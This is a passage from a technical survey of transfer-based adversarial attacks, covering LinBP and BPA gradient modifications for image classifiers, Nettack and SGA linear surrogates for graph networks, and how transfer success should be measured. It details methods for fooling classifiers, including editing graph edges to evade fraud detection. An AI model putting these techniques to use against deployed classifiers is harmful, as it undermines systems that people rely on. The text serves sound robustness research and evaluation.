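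I-FGSM is a weak baseline on ImageNet. At ε = 0.05, a single ordinary FGSM step succeeded 36.09% of the time, and I-FGSM's 300 steps improved on that by less than three points. At ε = 0.03, I-FGSM succeeded less often than the single step, 22.18% of the time compared with 26.24%. The extra steps overfit to the surrogate, as described in the first section. A reviewer asked for MI-FGSM as the baseline. Guo and colleagues tested one attack that includes momentum, DI²-FGSM, which also varies the input at random. LinBP raised its average success rate at ε = 0.05 from 52.22% to 79.95%, so LinBP's gain doesn't depend on a weak baseline.

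LinBP adds little on ImageNet if the attacker takes only one step, raising the success rate at ε = 0.05 from 36.09% to 39.45%. Over 300 steps, the success rate rises to 75.53%. Nearly all the benefit on ImageNet comes from being able to take many steps without overfitting. On CIFAR-10, a single step gains more, raising the success rate from 35.63% to 49.15% at ε = 0.03.

### Where the original method fell short

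LinBP's advantage over ILA depends on the surrogate. In tests with PGD as the base attack, replacing ResNet-50 with Inception v3 reduced LinBP's lead to about two percentage points at a budget of 8/255 (51.40% against 49.12%). At 4/255, ILA was ahead (22.96% against 19.90%).

LinBP did worst on targeted attacks, which succeed only if the victim outputs one particular wrong label. The table shows success rates in per cent for targeted PGD at ε = 16/255.

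| Surrogate and dataset | PGD, other networks | LinBP, other networks | PGD, surrogate itself | LinBP, surrogate itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 63.85 | 90.42 | 98.82 | 99.98 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.23 | 6.74 | 100.00 | 99.16 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 0.14 | 0.33 | 99.98 | 4.26 |

In the last row, LinBP fails even on Inception v3, the model the attacker has complete access to. It hardly ever makes the model output the chosen label, while ordinary PGD does so almost every time. When any wrong label would do, LinBP fooled Inception v3 99.98% of the time. Many directions lead out of the correct class, but reaching one chosen class out of a thousand takes a more exact direction, which a vector that isn't the gradient of the loss may not provide. ILA also failed on Inception v3 itself, with a success rate of 2.02%.

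LinBP also had little effect on a ResNet that Mądry's group had trained on PGD examples to make it robust. At ε = 0.03 this network misclassified 37.10% of the LinBP examples and 36.60% of the ILA examples.

### A convergence theorem

Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, set out to prove that LinBP also helps in white-box attacks. Their network is Vσ(Wx), with one hidden layer of ReLUs and no biases. (They count it as two layers.) They assume that an ideal adversarial example x* exists and model the attack as a search for it. The attacker starts at x⁽⁰⁾, takes gradient steps of size η to reduce

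½‖f(x) − f(x*)‖²,

and clips the result to the perturbation budget. No real attacker knows x*, so this loss is only a device for measuring progress.

The theorem states that after any number of steps t, the expected distance to x* is at most as large with LinBP as with ordinary backpropagation. Distance here means the sum of the absolute differences over all inputs. The proof assumes that

- the entries of W and V are independent standard normal variables, so the network is random and untrained;
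- the entries of x* and x⁽⁰⁾ are also normal, with mean zero for x⁽⁰⁾;
- η is small enough that, in every coordinate and up to step t, the accumulated difference between the two methods stays below the remaining distance to x*.

The last condition becomes harder to meet as t grows, because the remaining distance shrinks with every step. Li and colleagues argue that attacks usually meet it, since they take at most a few hundred steps.

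The result follows from the average gradients. For a random unit with weights w, the average of w·ReLU(w·x) is x/2. LinBP's gradient is a weighted sum of such terms for x minus the same terms for x*, so on average it equals c(x − x*) for some positive constant c. A step against it leads straight towards x*. Ordinary backpropagation leaves out the units that are off at x, including those that are on at x*, and its average gradient is

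c(x − x*) + (c/π)(Θx* − (‖x*‖/‖x‖)·sin Θ·x),

where Θ is the angle between x and x*.

### Direction or step size

LinBP's average gradient is also longer, as Li and colleagues note, so with equal η it takes larger steps. In the simple case where x and x* have the same length and are at right angles, as random vectors in many dimensions nearly are, the ordinary average gradient is c(0.68x − 0.5x*) and LinBP's is c(x − x*). LinBP's is 1.67 times as long, but the two point only 9° apart. If the entries are normal, their signs agree in about 95% of coordinates. FGSM and I-FGSM use only the gradient's signs, so in this model they would take almost the same step with either gradient. The theorem is mostly about step length, and an attacker could get much of the same benefit by raising η.

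Averages over random weights don't show what happens in a particular network. Li and colleagues simulated ten random networks with 100 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs. LinBP's gradient was about 1.65 times as long as the ordinary one, but LinBP still got closer to x* when they scaled both gradients to the same length, so its direction must have been better too. One possible reason is that the ordinary gradient combines the weight vectors of only the ten or so active hidden units, while LinBP uses all twenty. The proof doesn't account for this because it replaces each gradient with its average.

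They also ran white-box attacks on trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. After five steps of at most 2/255, LinBP raised success from 71.37% to 97.80% on VGG-16 and from 66.97% to 90.23% on ResNet-50. After 500 steps, both methods succeeded every time. Li and colleagues rule out gradient length as the cause because they normalised the gradients. But they describe dividing each gradient by its largest entry rather than taking signs, so only the pixel with the largest entry moves by the full step, and a gradient spread more evenly over the pixels still moves the image further. The signed single-step attacks of Guo and colleagues are cleaner evidence that the direction matters. LinBP produced the large gain mentioned above on VGG-19 and a smaller one on ResNet-50, from 86.46% to 90.52% at ε = 0.05.

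When LinBP is used for training, its effects seem to come almost entirely from step length. Li and colleagues proved a similar theorem for learning the weights of a single ReLU layer, and networks trained with LinBP learned faster at first than those trained with ordinary backpropagation, but their final accuracy was only comparable. Normalising the gradients largely removed the advantage. With a tenfold higher learning rate, LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, failed to train with LinBP but still trained with ordinary backpropagation.

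### The Backward Propagation Attack

LinBP gives every skipped ReLU a slope of 1, however far below zero its input is. Wang, Tong and He's Backward Propagation Attack (BPA) instead uses a slope that depends on the input. BPA makes two changes to the backward pass and, like LinBP, leaves the forward pass unchanged.

For a ReLU with input z, it uses the derivative of the SiLU activation (the Swish function from the section on linear approximation),

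s(z)·(1 + z(1 − s(z))),

where s is the sigmoid. This slope is 0.5 at z = 0, 0.93 at z = 1 and 0.07 at z = −1. It dips to about −0.1 near z = −2.4 and approaches zero for very negative inputs.

The two-unit network shows that BPA can help because it gives most weight to the unit that a small change can switch on. At (−2, 0), the unit with input −0.2 gets a slope of 0.40, and the unit with input −2.6 gets −0.10. The combined gradient is about (0.32, 0.26), so the attacker raises both coordinates. This switches on the first unit once ε exceeds 0.14, whereas the LinBP direction needs ε > 1.

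The other change is to max-pooling, which normally sends the whole gradient to the largest value in each window and nothing to the others. BPA instead gives each value z a share proportional to exp(t·z). For a window containing 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, t = 10 sends 73% of the gradient to the largest value, 27% to the next, and less than 1% to the other two combined. With t = 0 the split is even, and as t grows it approaches that of ordinary max-pooling. Wang, Tong and He used t = 10 for ResNet-50 and t = 1 for VGG-19.

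### Masking the gradient and restoring it

BPA is based on the idea that the zeros from ReLU and max-pooling weaken transfer by cutting off part of the gradient. This explanation competes with the linear one. Wang, Tong and He tested BPA's explanation on ResNet-50 by adding zeros to the gradient and by removing them. The averages below are over nine victim models, for MI-FGSM with ε = 8/255.

They began by deleting random entries of the gradient between the second and third stages of the network. The transfer success rate fell from 26.7% to 25.2% with half the entries deleted and to 20.1% with nine tenths deleted. Deleting entries did hurt transfer, but the small drop at one half is weak support for the idea that zeros themselves do the harm. If they did, doubling their number should lower the success rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. Random deletion also differs from a ReLU mask,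 which always removes the inactive units.

Wang, Tong and He then replaced random zeros in the ReLU derivative with ones. The attack's success rate rose from 26.7% to 32.4% when they replaced half of the zeros, and was 32.3% when they replaced all of them. They describe the all-ones setting, which corresponds to LinBP, as the best, but the differences beyond one half are too small to rank the settings.

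With max-pooling, by contrast, replacing 30% of the zeros raised average success from 26.7% to 30.8%, but replacing all of them lowered it to 26.0%. Full replacement reduced success from 33.5% to 29.8% on the six ordinarily trained victims but raised it from 13.0% to 18.2% on the other three, which had been trained on adversarial examples made on several other networks (ensemble adversarial training). Setting every entry to one copies each gradient value across its whole pooling window, which blurs the perturbation. Blurred perturbations may work better against victims that have learned to resist finer patterns.

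Even the gain at 30% disappeared when the attack was PGD instead of MI-FGSM. The average was then 17.6% with or without the replacement. The softmax rule raised the average to 21.7%, a large effect given that ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer.

Wang, Tong and He also measured how much the loss rises per unit of ε when they add ε times the gradient to the image. The rise was 240.51 for BPA and 149.23 for ordinary backpropagation. They conclude that BPA's gradient is more relevant to the loss. But this measure also increases with the length of the gradient, so it has the same weakness as the convergence theorem.

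### Stronger attacks and other surrogates

BPA's experiments tested LinBP under conditions that Guo and colleagues had not tried. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the six ordinary victim models and the three with ensemble adversarial training. All attacks took ten steps with ε = 8/255 on ImageNet. VMI-FGSM is a stronger version of MI-FGSM that corrects each gradient using gradients at random nearby points.

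| Surrogate | Base attack | Ordinary: alone | LinBP | BPA | Ensemble-trained: alone | LinBP | BPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 22.2 | 37.6 | 46.6 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 18.1 |
| ResNet-50 | MI-FGSM | 33.7 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 13.3 | 15.5 | 25.2 |
| ResNet-50 | VMI-FGSM | 50.4 | 56.3 | 64.3 | 22.9 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| VGG-19 | PGD | 17.9 | 19.2 | 37.5 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 12.8 |
| VGG-19 | MI-FGSM | 26.6 | 26.8 | 47.6 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 17.0 |
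| VGG-19 | VMI-FGSM | 44.5 | 43.4 | 60.3 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 27.7 |

When attacks are crafted on ResNet-50, LinBP adds less to stronger base attacks. Adding it to VMI-FGSM gains six points on ordinary victims but nothing on ensemble-trained ones, and the combination fooled two of the latter slightly less often than VMI-FGSM alone. VMI-FGSM already averages gradients over a neighbourhood in which many ReLUs switch on and off, so it may already provide much of LinBP's benefit. BPA still added nine points to VMI-FGSM.

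With a VGG-19 surrogate, LinBP hardly helped, and it made VMI-FGSM worse. This is hard to reconcile with the original results. On CIFAR-10, with a VGG-19 surrogate, PGD and ε = 8/255, Guo and colleagues report that LinBP raised the success rate from 60.98% to 84.06%, while Wang, Tong and He report a rise from 52.4% to 54.1% on the same five kinds of victim. The 84.06% is even well above the 59.1% that Wang, Tong and He report for BPA. The number of steps and the choice of k could both contribute to the discrepancy, but nobody has shown which matters, so testers who use LinBP should check that it helps on their surrogate.

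The correction factor α may be part of the answer, since VGG-19 has no skip connections and therefore no α. On ResNet-50, replacing all the ReLU zeros with ones raised MI-FGSM's average on the six ordinary victims from about 34% to 41%, and LinBP raised it to 46%. If the replacement runs covered the same layers as LinBP and left out the correction, α accounts for about five points of LinBP's twelve-point gain. The results of combining LinBP with BPA also fit this explanation. With PGD, the combination did better than BPA alone on ResNet-50 (53.2% against 46.6%) and worse on VGG-19 (29.9% against 37.5%).

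Most of BPA's lead over LinBP on ResNet-50 comes from how it handles max-pooling. With only the ReLU slopes changed, BPA averaged 39.7% with PGD on ordinary victims, two points above LinBP, and its softmax rule for max-pooling added the remaining seven. The shape of the ReLU slope therefore matters less than the overall comparison suggests. Zhang, Benz and colleagues also tried a smooth, non-constant slope in *Backpropagating Smoothly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* and found it at least as good as LinBP's, so the gain doesn't require a constant slope.

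BPA may not apply directly to transformers, which often have neither ReLUs nor max-pooling. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) changes the surrogate's forward pass instead.

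## Linearised surrogates for graph networks

The image attacks above keep most of the surrogate nonlinear, because a deep network without any activations usually classifies badly. The standard graph network, however, has only one layer of activations, and a version trained without it is about as accurate. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) used such a fully linear version as the surrogate for Nettack, one of the first attacks on graph networks.

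### Node classification and graph convolution

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In Cora, a standard test set, each node is a scientific paper, each edge is a citation, and a paper's features record which words occur in it. The classifier learns from papers with known topics and predicts the topics of the others, a task called node classification. Fraud detection in social networks is the same kind of task, but there the people being classified may have a reason to add or delete edges, which is to avoid being caught.

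The graph convolutional network (GCN) mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by a weight matrix, applies a ReLU, and then mixes and multiplies once more:

Z = softmax(Â·ReLU(ÂXW₁)·W₂).

X has one row per node and one column per feature, and Â holds the mixing weights. Let d be a node's number of edges plus one, and d′ the same quantity for a neighbour. The node's own features get weight 1/d, and the neighbour's get weight 1/√(dd′). All other nodes get weight zero. Each round of mixing therefore roughly averages the features of a node and its neighbours, and two rounds bring in information from nodes up to two steps away.

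An attacker can thus change the prediction for one node, the target, by editing another. The attacker can also affect training, because a GCN usually trains on the whole graph, including the nodes it will later classify. The attack is called poisoning if the victim model trains on the altered graph, and evasion if the model keeps the weights it learned on the clean graph.

### A surrogate that is linear in the features but not in the edges

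Nettack's surrogate replaces the ReLU with the identity. The two mixing steps then combine into Â², the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix W, and the class scores become

Â²XW.

Zügner and colleagues train the surrogate's weights W on the clean graph. They assume that the attacker knows the graph and the training labels but not the victim's weights, so W is not derived from the victim. Because the surrogate is already linear during training, it does not need the repair that a trained image network needs after its ReLUs are deleted.

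They also drop the softmax. The attack compares the log-probabilities of two classes for the same node, and the softmax subtracts the same number from both, so it cancels. What remains is the surrogate's loss for a target v with original class c₀:

max over c ≠ c₀ of [Â²XW]_{v,c} − [Â²XW]_{v,c₀}.

The surrogate misclassifies the target when this is positive.

For a fixed graph, the scores are linear in X. Adding word i to node u raises the score of class c relative to c₀ by exactly (Â²)_{vu}(W_{i,c} − W_{i,c₀}), whatever other words the papers contain. The gradient therefore gives the exact effect of feature changes as long as the competing class c stays the same.

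The scores are not linear in the edges, so the effect of two edge changes together is generally not the sum of their separate effects. This is because Â appears squared, and because a new edge increases d for the nodes at both ends, which reduces the weights of all their other edges.

### Why gradients mislead when edges are discrete

An edge is either present or absent, so an attacker can't change it by a small amount, and adding a single edge can flip a prediction. In a toy case with one round of plain averaging, each node's own features give it a score that is positive if they favour the target's correct class. The target scores +1 and its only neighbour +0.6, so the mean is 0.8 and the prediction is right. If the attacker adds an edge between the target and a node that scores −2.5, the mean becomes (1 + 0.6 − 2.5)/3 = −0.3 and the prediction is wrong.

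To use a gradient here, the attacker has to let the new edge's weight w vary between 0 and 1. The mean is then (1.6 − 2.5w)/(2 + w), and its slope at w = 0 is −1.65. The gradient thus predicts a fall of 1.65, but the actual fall is 1.1. For deletions, the gradient underestimates the change. Deleting the edge to the neighbour at +0.6 raises the mean by 0.2, while the gradient predicts only 0.1. An attacker who ranks additions against deletions by their gradients may therefore choose the less effective change.

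The errors can be worse with two rounds of mixing and the GCN's weights. Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient against the actual change in loss for many edges and found that the two often differed widely, sometimes in sign.

The linear surrogate makes it cheap to avoid gradients for edges altogether. XW doesn't depend on the edges, so the attacker computes it once. The target's scores are then one row of Â² times XW, and only that row changes when an edge does. For two different nodes u and v, the entry of Â² is

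(1/√(d_u d_v)) · (a_uv/d_u + a_uv/d_v + Σ_k a_uk a_kv/d_k),

where a_uv is 1 if an edge joins u and v and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the neighbours that u and v share. Adding or deleting the edge between m and n changes only d_m, d_n and the few terms that contain them, so the attacker can subtract the old terms and add the new ones.

This takes constant time per entry, however large the graph is. The total time to test one edge grows with the number of nodes within two steps of the target, since each has an entry in the row. If the ReLU were kept, the two mixing steps would not combine into Â², and the attacker would have to recompute hidden features for every edge tested.

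### The greedy search

Nettack makes one change at a time.

1. Train W on the clean graph and compute XW.
2. List the permitted changes to edges and features.
3. Calculate the surrogate's loss after each permitted edge change, using the exact update, and after each feature change, using the gradient.
4. Make the change that gives the highest loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

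For a poisoning attack, the victim then trains on the altered graph.

The exact scores remove the error in judging a single change, but the search can still miss the best combination, because two changes that work only together will each look useless alone.

In a direct attack, the attacker edits the target's own edges and features. In an indirect attack, which Zügner and colleagues call an influencer attack, the attacker can edit only other nodes. In their tests, these were five random neighbours of the target. Indirect attacks affect the target's score less. Suppose we average twice over the toy graph, and the node at −2.5 has no other edges. Linking it to the target lowers the target's score from 0.8 to −0.08, but linking it to the target's neighbour lowers the score only to 0.25.

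The budget in the transfer tests is the target's number of edges plus two. High-degree nodes need more changes because each new edge makes up a smaller share of the average. If the toy target had 20 neighbours and the same mean of 0.8, one edge to a node at −2.5 would lower the mean only to 0.65, and it would take seven such edges to make it negative. But the budget is generous relative to the target's existing edges. An attacker can make five changes to a paper with three citation links, enough to delete all three and add two false ones.

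### Keeping the changes unnoticeable

People can judge by eye whether a change to an image is noticeable, but not whether a change to a graph of thousands of nodes is, so Zügner and colleagues require the altered graph to keep two statistical properties of the original.

The first constraint is on the degree distribution, meaning how many nodes have one edge, two edges and so on. This distribution roughly follows a power law in many real networks. A likelihood-ratio test compares fitting a single power law to the original and altered graphs with fitting a separate one to each, and the attacker may make a change only if the test statistic stays below 0.004. This threshold is very strict by the usual standards, since two independent samples from the same power law would fail 95% of the time. An attacker can meet it more easily than that figure suggests, because the altered graph shares nearly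 all its edges with the original and so isn't an independent sample.

The constraint on features lets the attacker delete any word from a paper but add only words that fit those already there. Fit is measured by a random walk that starts at one of the paper's words, chosen at random, and moves to a random word that has occurred alongside it in some paper. A new word is allowed if the walk reaches it with more than half the probability of reaching a word that has occurred alongside every word in the paper. Without this rule, the attack added words such as "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models. With the rule, typical additions to papers on probabilistic models were "difference" and "solve".

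The constraints weakened the attack only slightly. When the attacker could edit both edges and features, about three changes on average were enough to make the surrogate misclassify a target. Edge changes had more effect than feature changes.

### Results after retraining the victim

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer, and on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs. For each of five random data splits, they chose 40 targets from the test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the ten with the highest margin, the ten with the lowest, and 20 at random. The margin is how far the correct class leads the next one.

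The victims were a GCN with its ReLU, a column network (CLN, another kind of graph network) and DeepWalk. DeepWalk learns a vector for each node from random walks along the edges and ignores the features, so only edge changes can affect it. Each victim was trained from scratch on the altered graph. The table shows the percentage of targets that each victim still classified correctly.

| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, CLN | Cora, DeepWalk | Citeseer, GCN | PolBlogs, GCN |
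|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 82 | 88 | 93 |
| Nettack, direct | 1 | 17 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Gradient sign (FGSM), direct | 3 | 18 | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Random edges to other classes, direct | 61 | 52 | 46 | 60 | 36 |
| Nettack, indirect | 67 | 68 | 59 | 62 | 86 |

The direct attack fooled the GCN on nearly every target, although the surrogate had no ReLU and its weights stayed fixed during the attack, so a linear surrogate was good enough here. No run repeated the search with the ReLU restored, so the experiment doesn't show that the linear surrogate was better than a nonlinear one.

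On Cora, the exact scores were only slightly better than the gradient: the GCN still classified 1% of targets correctly after the exact-score attack and 3% after the gradient attack. On PolBlogs the gap was much larger, at 6% against 41%, and the gradient attack did worse than adding random edges. Random edges also did surprisingly well on Cora, fooling the GCN slightly more often than indirect Nettack did.

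Direct attacks still worked when the attacker saw only the 10% of the Cora graph nearest the target, while indirect attacks needed about 75%.

### How little accuracy the linear version loses

A year later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, arrived at the same linear model for a different reason. They wanted a faster classifier and suspected that most of a GCN's benefit came from averaging over neighbours, with the ReLU adding little. Their simple graph convolution (SGC) is

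softmax(ÂᴷXW),

where K is the number of mixing rounds. With K = 2 it has the same form as Nettack's surrogate. ÂᴷX contains no learned weights, so one can compute it in advance, and training reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the smoothed features.

The GCN and SGC scored 81.4% and 81.0% on Cora, 70.9% and 71.9% on Citeseer, and 79.0% and 78.9% on PubMed, a larger citation network. On a collection of newsgroup posts, SGC was slightly more accurate than the GCN (88.5% against 87.9%) and trained in 19 seconds, while the GCN took about 20 minutes.

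A linear model is at little disadvantage on the citation tests because they provide few labels. Cora's training set has only 140 nodes, so a more flexible model is unlikely to learn anything extra from it. Wu and colleagues suggest that SGC leads on Citeseer because it has fewer parameters and so overfits less. But SGC also did well on Reddit, which has 152,000 labelled training posts. It had an F1 score of 94.9 there, compared with 93.0 to 96.4 for other graph networks trained with labels.

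The linear model, SGC, does worse on some other tasks. It matched a comparable GCN at classifying whole graphs but fell far behind GIN, a more expressive graph network. Its average error in predicting properties of molecules was 0.03, against 0.01 for the best models. An attacker therefore has less reason to trust a linear surrogate on such tasks.

The GCN and SGC can disagree on individual nodes even when they are equally accurate. But both mix features with the same matrix Â, so a false edge brings the wrong neighbour's features into both.

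### Linear surrogates on larger graphs

Nettack becomes slow on large graphs because it considers an edge from each attacker node to every other node. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses SGC as the surrogate for a faster attack called SGA. With two mixing rounds, the target's scores depend only on nodes within two steps, so SGA works on that small part of the graph. For new edges, it considers only nodes in the class that the surrogate ranks second for the target, and keeps those with the largest gradients. SGA goes back to choosing edges by their gradients, but it recomputes the gradients after every change.

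Li and colleagues report that SGA was up to 1,976 times faster than Nettack in direct attacks on PubMed, with competitive success. They also divide the class scores by a constant before the softmax, to stop the gradient from vanishing when the surrogate is very confident. But the softmax cancels from their loss, as it does from Nettack's, so in exact arithmetic the division would only rescale every gradient equally, and it can help only by avoiding rounding errors.

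*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller speed-up of SGA over Nettack, using different implementations. For 50 targets on PubMed, Nettack took 424 seconds and SGA took 18 with a budget of one edge. With a budget of five edges, Nettack took 1,754 seconds and SGA took 20. On OGB-arXiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers, Nettack took about 20 minutes per target for a single edge, while SGA took about half a second once its surrogate was ready.

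### Where Nettack stands in 2026

Ngo and colleagues compared seven attacks in more than 453,000 training runs. They tuned the victim models as a practitioner would and used fixed budgets of one to five edges. Each run had 50 target nodes, including the ten with the most edges, the ten with the fewest, and others chosen by margin or at random.

The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified after one edge change and retraining. Neighbours usually belong to the same class in the three citation networks, but often don't in Squirrel and Chameleon, which consist of linked Wikipedia pages. FGA follows the gradient of a GCN. PR-BCD also uses a GCN and optimises over random blocks of possible edges. L¹D-RND, which needs no surrogate, decides at random whether to add or delete an edge. When adding one, it links the target to the best-connected node in a random sample.

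| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 33.5 | 36.4 | 34.1 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| SGA | 29.3 | 25.2 | 34.1 | 53.5 | 51.5 |
| FGA | 30.0 | 31.9 | 35.3 | 63.9 | 66.4 |
| PR-BCD | 32.8 | 34.3 | 29.6 | 70.3 | 64.8 |
| L¹D-RND | 15.5 | 16.3 | 9.7 | 34.7 | 35.6 |

Across all budgets and undefended victims, Nettack was the strongest attack on the citation networks, with an average rank of 1.64 out of seven. On the Wikipedia graphs it was second to last, with an average rank of 5.48.

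In Nettack's original evaluation, Zügner and colleagues found that the attack left only 5% of targets with more than 100 edges correctly classified, but its budget for such targets was also more than 100 changes. With at most five changes, even undefended victim models misclassified the benchmark's high-degree targets only 5% to 28% of the time. Including degree in the choice of targets lowered the attacks' success by 9.8 percentage points on average.

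Defences reduce misclassification much further. GNNGuard, which gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, held it on the citation networks to about 5% for evasion and 6% for poisoning with one edge. Against defended victims, L¹D-RND was the best attack in 37 of 90 settings. A surrogate's advantage can therefore disappear once the victim has a defence. However, GNNGuard is poorly suited to graphs where neighbouring nodes differ. On Chameleon it deleted every edge, so changing edges could have no effect.

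### Whether the choice of surrogate matters

Ngo and colleagues gave each attack one fixed surrogate, so their benchmark doesn't separate the effect of the surrogate from that of the search. On the citation networks, the differences between Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD are mostly within the variation between runs, although Nettack scores edges with a linear formula and the other two use a GCN. On Squirrel, Nettack fails, while SGA, which also has a linear surrogate, fools the GCN on more than half the targets. Linearity alone therefore can't explain Nettack's failure there, and something in its search, constraints or surrogate training must contribute.

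A surrogate that resembles the victim seems to help an attack. In evasion tests against a GCN, PR-BCD beat Nettack at every budget on Cora and Citeseer, but it lost this advantage against other kinds of graph network. Resemblance isn't decisive, since on OGB-arXiv SGA beat PR-BCD even against a GCN, fooling it on 36.7% of targets with one edge, compared with 23.3% for PR-BCD.

Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, based an attack on a different linear surrogate. It gives known fraudulent accounts a positive score and known honest ones a negative score, then spreads these scores along the edges. Like Nettack's surrogate, it is linear in the values assigned to the nodes but not in the edges. Nettack was stronger against a GCN, while Wang and Gong's attack was stronger against other classifiers that spread scores along edges, and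 against DeepWalk and similar methods. This too suggests that the surrogate should resemble the victim, but the two attacks also search differently.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, came closer to a controlled test. They used the same attack throughout, Mettack, and varied the surrogate model on which they computed it. Mettack lowers accuracy across the whole graph instead of targeting one node. The choice of surrogate mattered for this attack. Changes to the graph computed on a graph attention network (GAT), a nonlinear model that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, transferred best, while those computed on other models generally transferred poorly.

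## Testing whether an attack transfers

Published success rates for the same attack can differ by tens of percentage points because they depend on how the attack is tested. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues illustrates most of the choices a tester has to make. They attacked 1,000 photographs with ε = 16/255 and ten steps, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate for most methods, and tested the altered images on eight standard models and five defences.

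The table gives success rates in per cent. LinBP and BPA change only the backward pass, while the distribution relevant attack (DRA) fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better match the distribution of real images. DRA had the highest average success rate of the model-related attacks in the benchmark.

| Victim | MI-FGSM | LinBP | BPA | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | 99.9 | 100.0 | 96.2 | 94.3 |
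| VGG-16 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 96.9 | 96.8 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 53.4 | 81.2 | 94.5 | 97.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 37.4 | 47.5 | 84.9 | 95.0 |
| ViT (transformer) | 14.5 | 18.9 | 41.4 | 75.3 |
| PiT (transformer) | 22.5 | 22.7 | 50.2 | 77.7 |
| Visformer (transformer) | 26.2 | 44.0 | 75.1 | 88.7 |
| Swin (transformer) | 28.1 | 37.2 | 65.3 | 86.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.6 | 41.3 | 43.9 | 70.8 |
| HGD (removes noise) | 17.9 | 19.9 | 76.3 | 93.2 |
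| Randomised smoothing | 27.4 | 27.9 | 33.2 | 85.7 |
| NRP (removes perturbations) | 58.5 | 59.9 | 76.9 | 86.4 |
| DiffPure (the same, with a diffusion model) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 29.4 | 75.3 |
| Published average | 38.3 | 46.6 | 66.5 | 86.4 |
| Average without ResNet-50 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 64.0 | 85.8 |

### Which images count

A success rate is easiest to interpret if the test includes only images that every victim classifies correctly before the attack. Guo and colleagues chose their images this way. So did Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, which compares more than 30 attacks. Wang and colleagues instead divide the number of misclassified images by the total, so an image that the victim would misclassify even without the attack counts as a success.

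This probably explains why MI-FGSM appears in the table to fool the adversarially trained model more often than the undefended Inception-v3. Even plain I-FGSM, which transfers poorly everywhere else, scores 39.7% on the adversarially trained model. If this model misclassifies 39% of the images with no attack, then LinBP's 41.3% means LinBP fooled it on only about 4% of the rest.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports the error rate without an attack beside every result. Attacks computed on undefended surrogates with VNI-FGSM, a relative of MI-FGSM, produced an error rate of 30.0% on 17 defended ImageNet models, compared with 28.3% without an attack.

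Filtering for images that every victim classifies correctly leaves images that are easier than average, so attacks may succeed less often on them than on ordinary photographs. Adding a victim also changes which images are kept.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) measures transfer only on adversarial images that already fool the surrogate. This makes attacks that often fail on their own surrogate look better than they are. One of the paper's attacks fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 92.8% of images, and 66.3% of those, or 61.6% of all images, also fooled VGG-16.

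### The budget and the saved image

A larger budget raises success rates and can also widen the gap between two methods. Guo and colleagues found that, with PGD on ResNet-50, LinBP raised average success by about 10 points at ε = 4/255 (from 12.65% to 22.66%) and by about 30 points at ε = 16/255 (from 59.46% to 89.75%).

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that the usual test, which accepts any wrong label and uses ε = 16/255, overestimates transfer. A perturbation that large may damage the picture enough to confuse many models. They computed seven attacks on ResNet-50 and tried them on three newer networks. The strongest was OPS, which applies random transformations and noise while computing gradients. Its success rate fell from 71.9% at 16/255 to 14.3% at 4/255, where the other six attacks all scored below 9%.

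The fall doesn't show whether models share the direction, because a shared direction also has less effect when the perturbation is smaller. A useful control is to add random noise of the same size to the same images. If the noise causes nearly as many errors as the attack, the attack exploits little that the models share.

The victim should also receive the image in the form it would in practice. Ordinary image files store each colour value in steps of 1/255, but some studies test unrounded numbers. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend saving the images before testing them. Rounding matters most for small budgets. A budget of ε = 0.03 equals 7.65/255, so each colour value in a saved image can change by at most seven steps. Many classifiers also resize and crop their inputs. When Li and colleagues included this step, the average success rate of I-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate fell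 from 13.8% to 12.2%.

### Steps and computation

LinBP overfits less than I-FGSM, so a test with 300 steps favours it, while a test with ten may understate its benefit. Reporting both methods at several step counts would show whether the gain depends on the number of steps.

Attacks that run the same number of steps can still use different amounts of computation. The variance tuning in VMI-FGSM runs backpropagation 20 times per step. Li and colleagues compared it with a simple baseline that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. With the same number of backward passes, the baseline did better. They found the same for two other methods that average gradients. The averaging probably accounts for most of the benefit of all three methods, and it could be added to almost any attack.

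### The base attack

A weak base attack leaves more room for improvement. Li and colleagues tested methods on top of I-FGSM and on top of a stronger attack that combines momentum with noise, random resizing and shifting, and removal of random patches of the perturbation. They used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. The table shows the average success rate (%) on nine victim models, excluding the surrogate.

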